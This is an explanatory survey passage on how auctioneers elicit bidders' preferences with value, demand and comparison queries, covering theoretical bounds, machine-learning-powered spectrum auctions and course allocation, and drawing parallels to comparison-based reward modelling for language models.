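At prices of 3.5 for A and 5 for B, bidder 1's best surplus is 0.5. If the auctioneer raises A's price by 0.1, the best surplus falls to 0.4, so A must be in the bundle the bidder wants. Raising B's price instead leaves the best surplus at 0.5, so the bidder doesn't need B to get that surplus. The auctioneer can therefore find the demanded bundle with three questions, or with m + 1 questions when there are m items.

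| Kind of query the auctioneer uses | To find a bundle's value | To find the best surplus | To find the demanded bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | Exponentially many | Exponentially many |
| Indirect utility | 1 | 1 | m + 1 |
| Demand | mt | mt + 1 | 1 |

A demand query is powerful because the bidder searches through every bundle without help before answering, not because of the form of the answer.

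Without a demand query, an auctioneer could find a bidder's favourite bundle by announcing prices and having the bidder choose between two bundles at a time. With ten items there are 1,024 bundles, including the empty one. Each answer eliminates at most one bundle, so finding the favourite takes 1,023 comparisons. For m items, one demand query therefore replaces 2^m − 1 comparisons, unless the auctioneer knows something about the form of the bidder's preferences.

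Labellers sometimes pick the best of N responses, a task that lies between the two. The winner beats N − 1 others, so one pick gives as much information about the favourite as N − 1 comparisons. Picking the best of four at a time, a person could find the best of 1,024 candidates in 341 picks. But somebody has to produce the N responses first, and the labeller has to read them all, whereas a bidder answering a demand query can name a bundle that nobody has mentioned.

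The number of queries also doesn't measure how much effort a bidder needs to answer them. Hudson and Sandholm dropped rank queries from their more flexible designs because a bidder would probably have to value and sort every bundle to answer one. Demand queries may take similar effort, although some bidders have shortcuts.

An auctioneer may need very few questions when one bidder can do the whole search. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) credits Nisan with an example in which one bidder has additive preferences and the other's can take any form. The auctioneer asks the additive bidder for the value of each item, announces those values as prices, and lets the other bidder choose. The second bidder's choice then gives the two bidders the highest total value. With ten items, this takes ten value queries and one demand query. Replacing the demand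 query with comparisons could take 1,023 of them.

### What polynomially many queries guarantee

For general valuations, no practical method finds the best allocation, so the comparison turns to how much of the best total each kind of query can guarantee. A guarantee within a factor of c means that the auctioneer always gets at least 1/c of that total. Blumrosen and Nisan give a method that uses demand queries:

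1. Ask each bidder which bundle of the unsold items has the highest value per item.
2. Give the winning bundle to the bidder whose value per item is highest, and remove both from the auction. Repeat until the items or the bidders run out.
3. Ask every bidder what all the items together are worth. If one bidder's answer beats the total so far, sell everything to that bidder.

The auctioneer can answer the question in step 1 with several demand queries. Each query sets the same price for every item, and the auctioneer searches for the highest price at which the bidder still wants something. The bundle the bidder wants at that price has the highest value per item.

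This method comes within a factor of min(n, 4√m) of the best allocation's value. The proof splits the bundles in the best allocation into large ones, with more than √m items, and small ones. There are fewer than √m large bundles, and step 3 ensures that the method does at least as well as any single one of them. Each sale in step 2 can block at most as many small bundles as it has items, and none of these was worth more per item than the bundle sold. The blocked bundles are therefore worth at most √m times as much in total as the bundle sold. Apart from the constant, no method that uses a feasible amount of communication can do much better.

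Value queries do much worse. Blumrosen and Nisan prove this by splitting m items evenly into k secret sets, one for each bidder. A bundle is worth 1 to a bidder if it contains their secret set or more than half of all the items, and 0 otherwise. The auctioneer can reach a total value of k by giving each bidder their secret set. But a bundle of at most half the items, chosen without knowing the secret sets, contains a given one with probability at most 2^(−m/k).

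With 1,000 items and 20 bidders, each secret set has 50 items. An auctioneer using value queries may need 2^50 of them, about a quadrillion, to distinguish this case from one in which the best total is 1. With demand queries, the auctioneer would need only 20, one per bidder. At a price of 0.001 per item, each bidder's secret set is the cheapest bundle worth 1 to them, so they ask for it.

With 100 bidders, the secret sets have ten items and the same argument requires only 1,024 value queries. The argument stops working when k is around m/log m, so the theorem states that polynomially many value queries can't guarantee better than a factor of order m/log m. An older method comes close to this limit by dividing the items into about log m fixed lots and asking for the value of every combination of lots. For 1,024 items, this takes ten lots and 1,023 queries per bidder. It guarantees 1/324 of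 the best total, compared with 1/128 from the demand-query method when there are many bidders. Both guarantees are poor, but the difference grows with the number of items.

### Substitutes and complements

These limits apply when the bidder could have any valuation in which adding items never lowers a bundle's value. If the valuation is additive, m value queries, one per item, reveal all of it. The auctioneer can then predict the answer to every demand query, because the bidder buys each item priced below its value to them.

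The same is nearly true of gross substitutes, or just substitutes, the wider class of preferences in which raising one item's price never makes a bidder drop another. This class includes additive bidders and bidders who want only one item. Paes Leme's *Gross Substitutability* describes a greedy procedure for finding what such a bidder demands. It starts with no items, repeatedly adds whichever item raises the surplus most, and stops when no item raises it. The procedure works at all prices if and only if the preferences are substitutes.

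The auctioneer can run the procedure itself by asking the bidder value queries. With m items, the first step takes m queries, the second m − 1, and so on, for a total of at most m(m + 1)/2. For ten items, at most 55 value queries can therefore replace a demand query. Comparisons at the announced prices also work, because each step only has to find the best of the remaining additions, including adding nothing. For ten items, this takes at most 55 comparisons instead of 1,023.

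Submodular preferences, in which an item adds less the more the bidder already has, include all substitutes preferences and others. Paes Leme's survey describes a bidder who values three items at 1, 1 and 2, and no bundle at more than 2. Suppose the items cost 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2. The greedy procedure takes the third item, for a surplus of 0.8, and then stops because nothing else adds value. The first two items together would have given a surplus of 1. With complements, which are worth more together than apart, the procedure may buy nothing. Blum and colleagues use the example of a left and a right shoe. If neither has any value alone, a greedy buyer won't buy the first one.

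Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák (2007), in *Tight Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions*, worked out how much value queries can achieve for several such classes. For submodular preferences, they consider two bidders with the same valuation and a secret division of the items into two equal groups. If a bundle contains a share x₁ of the first group and x₂ of the second, its value is one of the following:

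- 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), so that a whole group is worth 1 and the best total is 2, or
- 1 − (1 − x)², where x is the average of the two shares, so that any half of the items is worth 0.75 and the best total is 1.5.

The two formulas agree whenever x₁ = x₂. A large bundle chosen without knowing the groups almost always has nearly equal shares of both, and Mirrokni and colleagues adjust the formulas so that small imbalances don't change the answer. Without exponentially many value queries, the auctioneer can't tell which case applies, so it can't guarantee more than 75% of the best total. With many bidders this limit falls to 63%, but an auctioneer using demand queries can guarantee slightly more than 63%.

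| Preferences | Share of the best total that value queries can guarantee | Share that demand queries can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Additive or substitutes | All | All |
| Submodular | 63% | Slightly over 63% |
| Subadditive (a bundle is never worth more than its parts) | About 1/√m | Half |
| General, including complements | At most about (log m)/m | About 1/√m with many bidders |

The gap between value and demand queries is largest in the third row. Although that row has no complements, value queries guarantee a share that shrinks towards zero, while demand queries guarantee half.

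*When Are Welfare Guarantees Robust?* (Roughgarden, Talgam-Cohen and Vondrák, 2017) shows that preferences close to additive can be much harder to handle than additive ones, depending on what "close" means. The paper starts from valuations that are additive apart from a fixed amount the bidder has even without winning anything, as when a firm that is hiring already has some staff. Letting every value deviate by a small percentage is enough to make value queries exponentially weaker than demand queries again, while demand queries still guarantee nearly the best total value. In the paper's example, each bidder wants only the items in a secret set chosen at random. A bundle picked without knowing that set almost always contains close to the expected number of items from the set, and the deviations hide the small differences that remain. The fixed amount keeps those differences small in percentage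 terms even when the bundle has only a few items.

If the fixed amount is zero, value queries about single items give the value of any bundle to within the same small percentage, so the difficulty disappears. It returns if the deviations can be a fixed size rather than a fixed percentage. These are worst cases, and the deviations stay the same however often the auctioneer repeats a query. Averaging reduces a labeller's random errors, so they are less harmful in that respect.

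### What value queries alone can learn

Value queries can still be useful when some items are complements. In *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm studied valuations that a bidder could write as a formula in which each item appears once. The formulas combine items with three operations. SUM adds the values of its inputs, MAX takes the highest, and ALL adds them but gives 0 if any input is missing. A holidaymaker might use ALL to combine a flight to a city with a hotel there, and MAX to choose between destinations.

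If a formula contains only SUM and MAX, the auctioneer needs the value of each item and each pair, which takes 55 queries for ten items. Two items meet at a SUM if the pair is worth the sum of their values, and at a MAX if it is worth only as much as the more valuable item. Knowing this for every pair is enough to reconstruct the formula. Adding ALL makes the procedure more complicated, but the number of queries still grows only with the square of the number of items.

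The other class suits a bidder who has tasks to do, each with its own value and list of required tools. The value of a bundle is the total value of the tasks it makes possible. To find a task, the auctioneer starts with all the tools and removes them one by one, putting a tool back whenever its removal would bring the value to zero. The remaining tools are the ones that one task requires. The auctioneer subtracts the value of that task from all later answers and repeats the process. The number of queries is roughly the number of tasks times the number of tools.

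Both methods depend on knowing the form of the valuation in advance, and errors can add up. If a bidder's true values always stay within δ of some formula with SUM and MAX, the procedure of Zinkevich and colleagues learns a function whose error on a bundle of n items is less than (6n + 1)δ, which is 61δ for ten items.

### Learning a valuation and finding an allocation

A developer's task is closer to learning a whole valuation than to finding an allocation. Blum and colleagues show that either problem can be much harder than the other.

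In one example, a bidder is happy with any bundle that has at least a certain number of items, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size. Learning the valuation means finding the secret bundle, which for 20 items can take at least 167,960 value queries. Finding an optimal way to divide the items between two such bidders takes only about eight queries. The auctioneer uses binary search to find the first bidder's minimum size, then finds two bundles of that size that the bidder likes. If the other bidder is happy with the items left over from one of these bundles, that division is optimal. If not, it is optimal to give the first bidder the other bundle.

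In the reverse example, the items form a square grid. One bidder is satisfied by any complete row and the other by any complete column. With these sets alone, they can't both be satisfied, because every row crosses every column. The auctioneer then tosses a coin for each item. The row bidder is also satisfied by all the items that land heads, and the column bidder by all those that land tails. Only this division satisfies both bidders, and finding it in a 20-by-20 grid takes more than 500,000 value queries on average.

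Demand queries don't solve this problem. The heads make up about half the grid, so they almost always cost more than the cheapest row, and the row bidder asks for the row. The bidder therefore almost never asks for the useful bundle. But learning either valuation approximately would take only polynomially many queries, because missing one rare bundle hardly affects accuracy on typical ones. A reward model with high average accuracy could likewise miss the best response if that response is unlike those the labellers saw.

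### Why order queries can't compare bidders

The auctioneer can't maximise total value with order queries alone, however many they ask. In the two-item auction, both bidders rank the pair first, but bidder 1 prefers A to B and bidder 2 prefers B to A. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 10. If bidder 2 valued the pair at 30 instead of 9, neither ranking would change, so every order query would get the same answer, but the best allocation would give both items to bidder 2.

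Order queries can still narrow the choice. Two of them are enough to rule out giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2, because both bidders prefer the reverse. The auctioneer then needs only four of the six values in the table to choose among the other three ways of handing out both items. Hudson and Sandholm therefore recommend mixing order queries with other kinds.

They also point out that adding up bidders' values is meaningful only if the values are in a common unit, and they assume that everyone answers in money. A comparison can supply that unit if one of the options is a sum of money, as in "would you rather have this bundle or 7.50 dollars?" If each amount is chosen to halve the remaining range, four such questions are enough to find a whole-number value from 0 to 15. Responses with verified ratings could serve a similar purpose for labellers. A labeller who finds a new response better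 than one rated 5 and worse than one rated 7 has placed it on the rating scale using only comparisons.

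## Simulated auctions that mix cheap and costly questions

The limits in the last two sections mostly apply to worst cases. Researchers test how a mix of questions performs in more ordinary auctions by simulating bidders with known valuations, having a program question them, and comparing the resulting allocation with the best one.

### Alternating comparisons and values

In Hudson and Sandholm's 2002 simulations, the auctioneer records a lower and an upper bound on each bidder's value for every bundle, along with arrows between bundles that show the bidder's established preferences. Before the first question, arrows already run from each bundle to the smaller bundles inside it, because an extra item never makes a bundle worth less.

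One answer can tighten many bounds. If bidder 1 in the two-item auction values the pair at 8, neither A nor B can be worth more than 8. If the bidder then says it prefers A to B and values A at 4, B's upper bound falls to 4, although the auctioneer never asked for B's value.

The auctioneer also lists every possible allocation and deletes any that the record shows to be no better than another on the list. It stops asking questions when one allocation is left, or when all the remaining ones have the same known value. It has then found a best allocation and proved that no other is better.

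With two bidders, ten items and only value queries, this took an average of 361 of the 2,046 possible queries when the auctioneer chose at random among bundles that a bidder could still win. Choosing at random among all bundles took almost all 2,046. Asking about the bundle that appeared in the most remaining allocations, which seems cleverer, took at least about half.

The mixed policy alternates between order queries and value queries. For an order query, the auctioneer takes two allocations it can't yet rank and asks one bidder whether they prefer their bundle in the first or the second. When an order query cost a tenth as much as a value query, the average cost was 324, 10% less than with value queries alone.

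Because the policy alternates between the two kinds of query, a cost of 324 implies about 295 of each. The 295 comparisons therefore saved about 66 value queries, so each was worth about 0.22 of a value query. If comparisons cost more than that, the policy would cost more than asking for values alone. Even if they cost nothing, it would save only 18%. These figures are rough because the averages come from ten random auctions.

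The saving is modest for three reasons. The auctioneer can infer many orderings without asking, because extra items never reduce a bundle's value. The policy also asks one comparison per value query regardless of query costs, and picks the pair arbitrarily. Finally, a proof requires amounts, since Hudson and Sandholm show that for every bidder who doesn't win all the items, the auctioneer must establish an upper bound on the value of the full set, and comparisons between bundles can't supply one.

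The saving grows as comparisons get cheaper, and Hudson and Sandholm suggest asking several for each value query when they are very cheap. Comparisons would also matter more if extra items could make a bundle worse. The auctioneer could then infer nothing about one bundle's value from another's, and with only value queries would have to ask for all 2,046 values.

Hudson and Sandholm also tried replacing exact values with estimates that bidders refine on request. In their model, a bidder who spends a fifth of the full effort on a bundle worth 100 can report that it is worth at least 45, or at most 155. With two bidders and eight items, estimates alone took 230 units of effort on average, while alternating them with comparisons took 172, or 25% less. These totals imply about 570 rounds of estimation instead of 1,150. Comparisons helped more with estimates than with exact values, perhaps because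 the auctioneer could often settle the allocation without learning most values precisely.

### The combinatorial clock auction and its automated versions

Governments already run auctions that start with one kind of question and finish with another. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero, Lubin and Seuken, 2021) reports that ten countries used one such design, the combinatorial clock auction, to sell spectrum between 2012 and 2014, raising about $20 billion.

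In the clock phase, the auctioneer asks demand queries at rising prices, often adding 5% to the price of each item that too many bidders want. This can take more than 100 rounds, usually no more than two a day. In the supplementary round, bidders can typically state values for up to 500 further bundles. Canada's 2014 auction had 2^98 possible bundles, and several bidders used all 500 bids.

The auctioneer scores each bundle and picks the allocation with the highest total score. A bundle's score is the bidder's stated value, if there is one. Otherwise it is the highest price at which the bidder asked for the bundle, which is a lower bound on the value and can be far below it.

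Two automated designs each use only one kind of question. Both train a small neural network for each bidder to predict the value of every bundle.

- ML-CCA, which Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, introduced, uses only demand queries. The auctioneer predicts what each bidder would ask for at various prices. It raises the prices of items with too much predicted demand and lowers those with too little, until it finds the prices most likely to clear the market, meaning that the bidders' requests fit together and use up every item.
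- BOCA, from *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022), uses only value queries. The auctioneer starts with randomly chosen bundles. It then makes an optimistic estimate of each bundle's value, with more optimism where the network is uncertain. It finds the allocation with the highest optimistic total and asks each bidder to value their part of it.

In one simulated market, ML-CCA found market-clearing prices in 56% of auctions, compared with 3% for the ordinary clock auction. Such prices prove that the allocation is optimal, so the auctioneer can stop.

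*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an auction can finish sooner on average by starting with a price that is not the most likely to clear the market. Two bidders want one item. They value it at 6 and 5 with probability 40%, at 4 and 3 with probability 35%, and at 2 and 1 with probability 25%. A price between 5 and 6 is the most likely to attract exactly one buyer, but if it attracts none, the auctioneer can't tell which of the other two cases applies. Starting there takes 1.85 rounds on average. A price between 3 and 4 is slightly less likely to succeed, but if it fails, the auctioneer learns whether to raise or lower it, so the average is 1.65 rounds. The paper's learned policies averaged 1.65 rounds, compared with 1.85 for an existing Bayesian rule.

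### Demand queries first, value queries after

In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias and colleagues combine the two designs in a hybrid auction called MLHCA. In their tests, each bidder answers 100 queries:

1. The auctioneer asks 20 demand queries with rising prices, as in the clock auction.
2. It trains the networks on the answers and asks 20 more demand queries, choosing the prices as ML-CCA does. If the market clears, the auction ends.
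3. It asks 60 value queries. The first is a special one, the bridge bid. For the rest, the auctioneer predicts the best allocation and asks each bidder to value their bundle in it, skipping bundles they have already valued. (Some rounds leave out one bidder, to discourage false answers.)

Demand queries come first because the auctioneer doesn't yet know which bundles matter. Soumalias and colleagues compare a value query about a random bundle to asking someone who wants to bake a cake what they would pay for 30 frying pans and 500 coconuts. A demand query is like showing that person the price of everything and asking what they want to buy, which they can easily answer.

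But demand queries may never elicit a bundle that is part of the best allocation. Suppose an auctioneer sells ten identical items. Bidder 1 wants only one and values it at 100. Bidder 2 values x items at 9x + x²/25, so each extra item is worth slightly more than the one before. The best allocation gives one item to bidder 1 and nine to bidder 2, for a total value of 100 + 84.24 = 184.24.

Bidder 2 values all ten items at 94, or 9.4 each. At any price below 9.4 they want all ten, and above it they want none, so they never ask for nine. Because the auctioneer can only award bundles that bidders have requested or reported a value for, it can achieve a total value of at most 100, which is 54% efficient. More demand queries don't help, and neither does asking for the true values of the bundles already requested. Soumalias and colleagues construct similar auctions in which the limit is as close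 to 50% as one likes.

This is consistent with the earlier result that demand queries can find the value of any bundle, because that method needs a separate price for each item and these ten items share one price. With separate prices, the auctioneer could make nine items free and the tenth too expensive to buy.

One value query solves the problem. The auctioneer knows from the demand queries that bidder 1 values an item at about 100 and that bidder 2 switches from ten items to none at a price of about 9.4. A network that fits a straight line to bidder 2's answers predicts that nine items are worth about 84.6. The predicted best allocation is therefore the correct one, and the auctioneer next asks bidder 2 what nine items are worth.

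### The bridge bid

Switching to value queries is risky because the auctioneer then compares true values with prices that may be far too low. Soumalias and colleagues illustrate this with two items. Bidder 1 values A at 400, B at 2 and the pair at 400. Bidder 2 values A at 1.1 and B at 0.

At a price of 1 for each item, both bidders ask for A. When A's price rises to 1.2, only bidder 1 still wants it. The auctioneer now counts A as worth 1.2 to bidder 1 and gives it to that bidder, which happens to be optimal. Suppose the auctioneer then uses the first value queries to ask bidder 1 what B is worth and bidder 2 what A is worth. They answer 2 and 1.1. The total of 3.1 is more than 1.2, so the auctioneer switches to giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2, and efficiency falls from 100% to less than 1%.

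The bridge bid prevents this by requiring each bidder to report a value for the bundle they would win if the auction stopped after the demand queries. Here, bidder 1 reports a value of 400 for A, so a value of 3.1 is no longer enough to change the allocation.

This protection holds in general because, after the bridge bid, the auctioneer knows the true total value of its current allocation. It will switch only to an allocation with a higher recorded total, and if bidders answer truthfully, a recorded total is never more than the true one. Efficiency therefore can't fall below its level at the end of the demand queries. A developer could take a similar precaution by rating the response that comparisons favour before rating its rivals.

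In the most realistic simulated market, a model of Canada's 2014 auction, leaving out the bridge bid lowered efficiency by 7.3 percentage points at the switch. The recorded total rose by more than 70% at the same time, so an auctioneer who didn't know the true values would have seen what looked like a large improvement. It took 20 value queries to make up the loss. The effect was smaller in the other markets, where stronger competition had pushed prices closer to true values.

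Demand queries can cause a similar drop on their own. In the two-item example, if the auctioneer raises A's price to 401, bidder 1 asks for B at a price of 1. With bidder 2's earlier request for A at 1, the recorded total is 2, which again displaces the best allocation. In one simulated market, the ordinary clock auction was more efficient on average after 5 rounds than after 100.

### Results in four simulated markets

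Soumalias and colleagues tested the designs on four standard models of spectrum auctions. GSVM and LSVM each have 18 licences, and their bidders gain extra value from combining licences. In LSVM, that extra value depends on how close together the licences are. SRVM models British auctions and has 29 licences of three kinds. MRVM, the Canadian model, has ten bidders and 98 licences of 42 kinds. The table gives the average efficiency loss, which is the percentage of the best possible total value that the final allocation fails to achieve.

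| Market | Hybrid | Value queries only (BOCA) | Demand queries only (ML-CCA) | Clock phase only | Hybrid in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00 | Not reported | 1.77 | 9.60 | 0.28 |
| LSVM | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 | 5.12 |
| SRVM | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| MRVM | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 | Not tested |

The hybrid had the smallest loss in every market and needed fewer questions. In MRVM, it beat BOCA's final result after 54 queries and ML-CCA's after 74.

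ML-CCA and the hybrid ask the same first 40 questions, so the later difference between them comes from the hybrid's switch to value queries. In MRVM, ML-CCA's last 50 demand queries raised efficiency by only 0.3 points, whereas the hybrid's last 30 value queries raised it by more than 1.8. Asking ML-CCA's bidders to value every bundle they had requested reduced its loss only from 6.94% to 6.68%. The hybrid's advantage therefore seems to come from asking about bundles that bidders had not requested, and not just from replacing prices with values.

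The evidence about order is weaker. The reversed auction begins with 80 value queries, 20 of them about random bundles, and ends with 20 demand queries. Its loss in LSVM was 5.12%, about 5 percentage points higher than the hybrid's, and the final demand queries brought no improvement in any of the three markets tested. But the hybrid uses 40 demand queries and 60 value queries, so the experiment changed the proportions as well as the order. BOCA used no demand queries and lost only 0.39% in LSVM, so the lack of early demand queries can't by itself explain the reversed auction's loss. BOCA also deliberately explores uncertain bundles, which the reversed auction doesn't. In SRVM, the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

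All these comparisons also fix the number of questions, not the effort of answering them. They count a demand query the same as a value query, although a bidder has to consider every bundle to answer a demand query. Soumalias and colleagues argue that real bidders find demand queries easier early on, because they can compare options without valuing them. They base this on common sense and conversations with practitioners, and note that there is little research on it. Hudson and Sandholm's smaller experiment is closer to the problem of a budget measured in labelling time, since it at least gives each kind of question its own cost.

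### What a network learns from each kind of answer

To explain the hybrid's results, Soumalias and colleagues trained networks on 60 answers from one bidder in MRVM and measured how well the networks predicted the bidder's other values. They tested the networks on random bundles and on bundles that the bidder would request at various prices. The second set matters more for the auction because it contains the bundles the bidder might reasonably win.

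The networks learn differently from the two kinds of answer. For a value query, training reduces the error in the predicted value. For a demand query, training first finds the bundle with the highest predicted surplus (value minus price) at the same prices. If the bidder chose a different bundle, the loss is the difference between their predicted surpluses. Suppose a network predicts a value of 4 for A and 10 for A and B together, when A costs 3.5 and B costs 5. The predicted surplus is 1.5 for the pair and 0.5 for A. If the bidder chose A, the loss is 1, and training will lower the pair's predicted value relative to A's.

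The table shows R², a measure of accuracy. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average value, and a negative score means worse than that. The "shift allowed" columns ignore any error that is the same for every bundle.

| Training answers | Random bundles | Random bundles, shift allowed | Requested bundles | Requested bundles, shift allowed |
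|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 demand | 0.24 | 0.83 | −3.07 | 0.76 |
| 60 value | 0.73 | 0.74 | −10.07 | 0.20 |
| 40 demand and 20 value | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

On random bundles, the network trained only on demand queries scores 0.24, but 0.83 once a constant shift is allowed. It has learned the differences between bundles fairly well, but its values are all too high, or all too low, by a similar amount, because a demand query mainly reveals differences. Bidder 1 in the original two-item auction values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8, and asks for A when A is priced at 3.5 and B at 5. If all three values were 10 higher, every surplus would also rise by 10, and the bidder would still ask for A. The level of the values would show only if prices rose until the bidder preferred to buy nothing. Comparisons similarly leave the zero point of a reward model undetermined.

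Demand answers are enough for choosing the next prices, which depend only on differences between bundles' values. A shift in the predicted values of all bundles can matter when the auctioneer decides whether a bidder should win anything, because it changes how each bundle compares with winning nothing. In the mixed training set, 20 value queries were enough to correct most of the shift.

The network trained on value queries about random bundles has a different weakness. It does well on other random bundles but very badly on those the bidder would request, and allowing a shift raises its score on the requested bundles only to 0.20. Almost none of its training bundles were especially attractive to the bidder, and it underestimates the value of bundles that are.

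Mixing the answers didn't always give the best predictions. In GSVM and SRVM, which are easier to learn, value queries alone did well on both test sets. In LSVM, the network trained only on demand queries scored 0.99 on requested bundles, compared with 0.88 for the mix. The hybrid still won there, so its success can't be due simply to better predictions of requested bundles. A second advantage may be that its value queries always concern bundles that fit together into one allocation, whereas the bundles bidders request often overlap.

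### Correcting ratings with comparisons

The hybrid auction asks for exact values in its later questions. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reverses this order, starting with numerical ratings and then using comparisons to correct them.

They start from Course Match, which business schools such as Wharton use to assign students to courses. Each student rates courses from 0 to 100 and can add a bonus or penalty for any pair of courses. The system gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money, finds prices at which the courses roughly fill up, and assigns each student the schedule they rate highest among those they can afford.

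The ratings aren't very reliable. In a laboratory experiment by Budish and Kessler, students rated only half of the 25 courses on average and made about one of the 300 possible pair adjustments. About 16% would have preferred a different schedule, and for these students the median difference in utility was 13%.

The new design trains a network on each student's ratings, estimates prices, and then asks the student to compare whole schedules, mostly ones that the student can afford and that the network predicts they will like. In an example from Soumalias and colleagues, a student with a budget of 1 wants two of four courses. Courses 1 and 2 cost 0.6 each, and courses 3 and 4 cost 0.3 each.

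| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Chosen schedule | True value of that schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Student's ratings | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| After one comparison | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two comparisons | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The first comparison is between the two schedules with the highest predicted values, courses 2 and 4 against courses 1 and 4. The student prefers courses 1 and 4, so training raises the predicted value of course 1 and lowers that of course 2. The next comparison does the same for courses 3 and 4. Two comparisons are enough to find the best schedule, although three of the four predicted values are still slightly wrong.

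To get more out of each answer, the design keeps a sorted list of the schedules the student has compared. It places a new schedule by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Sorting ten schedules this way takes at most 25 comparisons and gives the order of all 45 pairs.

Training starts with the ratings, using strong safeguards against overfitting to their errors. It then adjusts the network to the comparisons, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. The safeguards are weaker at this stage because comparisons are assumed to be easier to answer and so more accurate.

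In simulations, ten comparisons per student raised average utility by 7–11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17–29%. Even one comparison brought a significant improvement. The gains also appeared when students had additive preferences, so they don't depend on courses affecting each other's value.

The hybrid auction starts with demand queries and asks for numbers later, while the course system starts with numerical ratings of individual courses, which together imply a value for every schedule. In both, the first answers give rough information about many options, and the remaining questions are about the options that look best. The two designs therefore support starting broadly and then concentrating on the leading candidates more than they support any fixed order of comparisons and ratings.

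### Which simulations allow for errors

| Simulation | Errors in the answers |
|---|---|
| Hudson and Sandholm, values and comparisons | None |
| Hudson and Sandholm, estimates | Answers are imprecise, but the stated bounds are always correct |
| Clock auction, ML-CCA, BOCA and the hybrid | None; bidders also answer truthfully |
| Course allocation | Ratings contain errors that match the laboratory data |

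Real bidders make mistakes. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory auctions in which people answered demand queries by considering only a few preselected bundles, which lowered efficiency by 4–11%. Soumalias and colleagues object that one of these experiments gave participants a formula for their values, which made value queries unusually easy and demand queries unusually hard. That is a fair criticism of comparing the two kinds of query, but it doesn't show that real bidders answer demand queries without error.

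Several of the methods would be sensitive to mistakes. Hudson and Sandholm's auctioneer permanently deletes allocations, so one wrong answer could eliminate the best one. The bridge bid protects against a loss only if no bidder overstates a value, because an overstated total can displace a better allocation. The hybrid can detect an error only if it makes the answers contradict each other, since no network can fit contradictory answers.

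The sorted list in the course design can also turn one wrong answer into several false orderings. Suppose it holds seven schedules, from best to worst, and a new one belongs just above the third. The student first compares the new schedule with the fourth and mistakenly prefers the fourth. The program then infers that the first four schedules are all better than the new one. This is wrong for both the third and the fourth, although the student never compared the new schedule with the third.

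## Adding up rewards across prompts, people and parts of a response

An auctioneer adds up values across bidders because the aim is the highest total, but can't add up the values of the items one bidder wins unless that bidder's preferences are additive. Reward-based training involves similar sums. Developers maximise the average reward over many prompts, usually on behalf of many people, and some also build the reward for a single response by adding scores for its parts. Prompts and people correspond to bidders, and the parts of a response correspond to items.

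### Comparisons can favour the wrong model

Order queries can't show which of two bidders values a bundle more. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove a similar result for prompts. They suppose a developer has preferences between whole models and must choose one from a feasible set. The labels are all correct comparisons between responses to the same prompt. No training method can always pick the model the developer most prefers, however many labels there are.

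The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer about a child's medicine dose, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. The developer's preferences could take either of these forms:

| | Model 1's advantage on the dose | Model 2's advantage on the poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference P | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Preference Q | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

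Both preferences produce the same labels, because model 1 wins on the dose and model 2 wins on the poem either way. A method that uses only the labels must choose the same model in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More comparisons of these responses would only produce the same labels again.

The result holds only if the developer must make a trade-off. If a third model could give model 1's dose and model 2's poem, it would be best under both preferences, and the comparisons alone would identify it. Real training does seem to involve trade-offs. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's runs, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts they tracked ended higher than it started.

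### How large the mistake can be

The theorem leaves open how much worse the chosen model might be. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) works this out for a simplified language model with a fixed set of strategies learned in early training, such as answering directly or checking every step. Further training only changes which strategy the model uses for which prompt, and the model can't distinguish between some prompts.

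In a version of their example with numbers filled in, the model can't distinguish three prompts, so it has to use one strategy for all of them.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

Strategy C has the highest total but isn't the best on any prompt. A beats C on two of the three prompts and wins four of its six comparisons, while C wins three of six. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would rank A first. If C were worth only 0.1 on prompt 3, every comparison would come out the same way, but A would have the highest total.

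Zhao and colleagues prove that, with S strategies, any method that learns from comparisons alone will sometimes produce a model whose utility is lower than the best achievable by a factor of order √S. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free, and nobody disagrees about them.

They suspect that careful reasoning often resembles strategy C, since double-checking helps on hard problems but looks like wasted effort on easy ones. To test this, they gave an AI model, standing in for a labeller, two correct answers to each of 50 questions. The model usually preferred the answer that didn't go back over earlier steps.

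A few ratings could prevent most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor if it also uses a number of ratings proportional to log²S. In the original voting result, each voter answers that many questions. Prompts correspond to voters here, so the developer would need that many ratings for each prompt, which is still far fewer than S when S is large. The result also assumes that all voters get the same winner, whereas a language model can use different strategies for prompts it can distinguish.

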